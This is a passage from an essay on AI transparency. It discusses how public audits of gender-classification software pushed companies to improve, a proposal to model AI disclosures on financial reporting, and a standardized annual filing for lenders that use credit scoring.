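Publicly comparing companies can have an effect even without a law. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified about 31 and 23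 per cent of these women respectively. Publicity was apparently enough to prompt the improvements, but the figures were embarrassing and easy to understand, the errors were easy to fix, and the companies had competitors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that business customers can put similar pressure on AI developers.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want AI companies to borrow from financial reporting. A company should decide who a report is for and include whatever could change that reader's decision, in a format that allows comparison with other companies and earlier years. Investors, for instance, may get little from the test scores that researchers want. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted similar recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope, so they are not neutral. Their advice fits the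 mortgage case well, but it covers only the report, and someone must also be able to act on what the report discloses.

A regulator could require every lender to file the same short return on credit scoring each year. It would state whether the lender uses automated scores, how often it refuses each group of applicants, and how many refusals it reverses after a complaint. A lender that uses no scores would have to say so and sign the statement. This requirement would remove most of the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues faced in New York, because failing to file would itself be a violation and the regulator could prove that a return was false.
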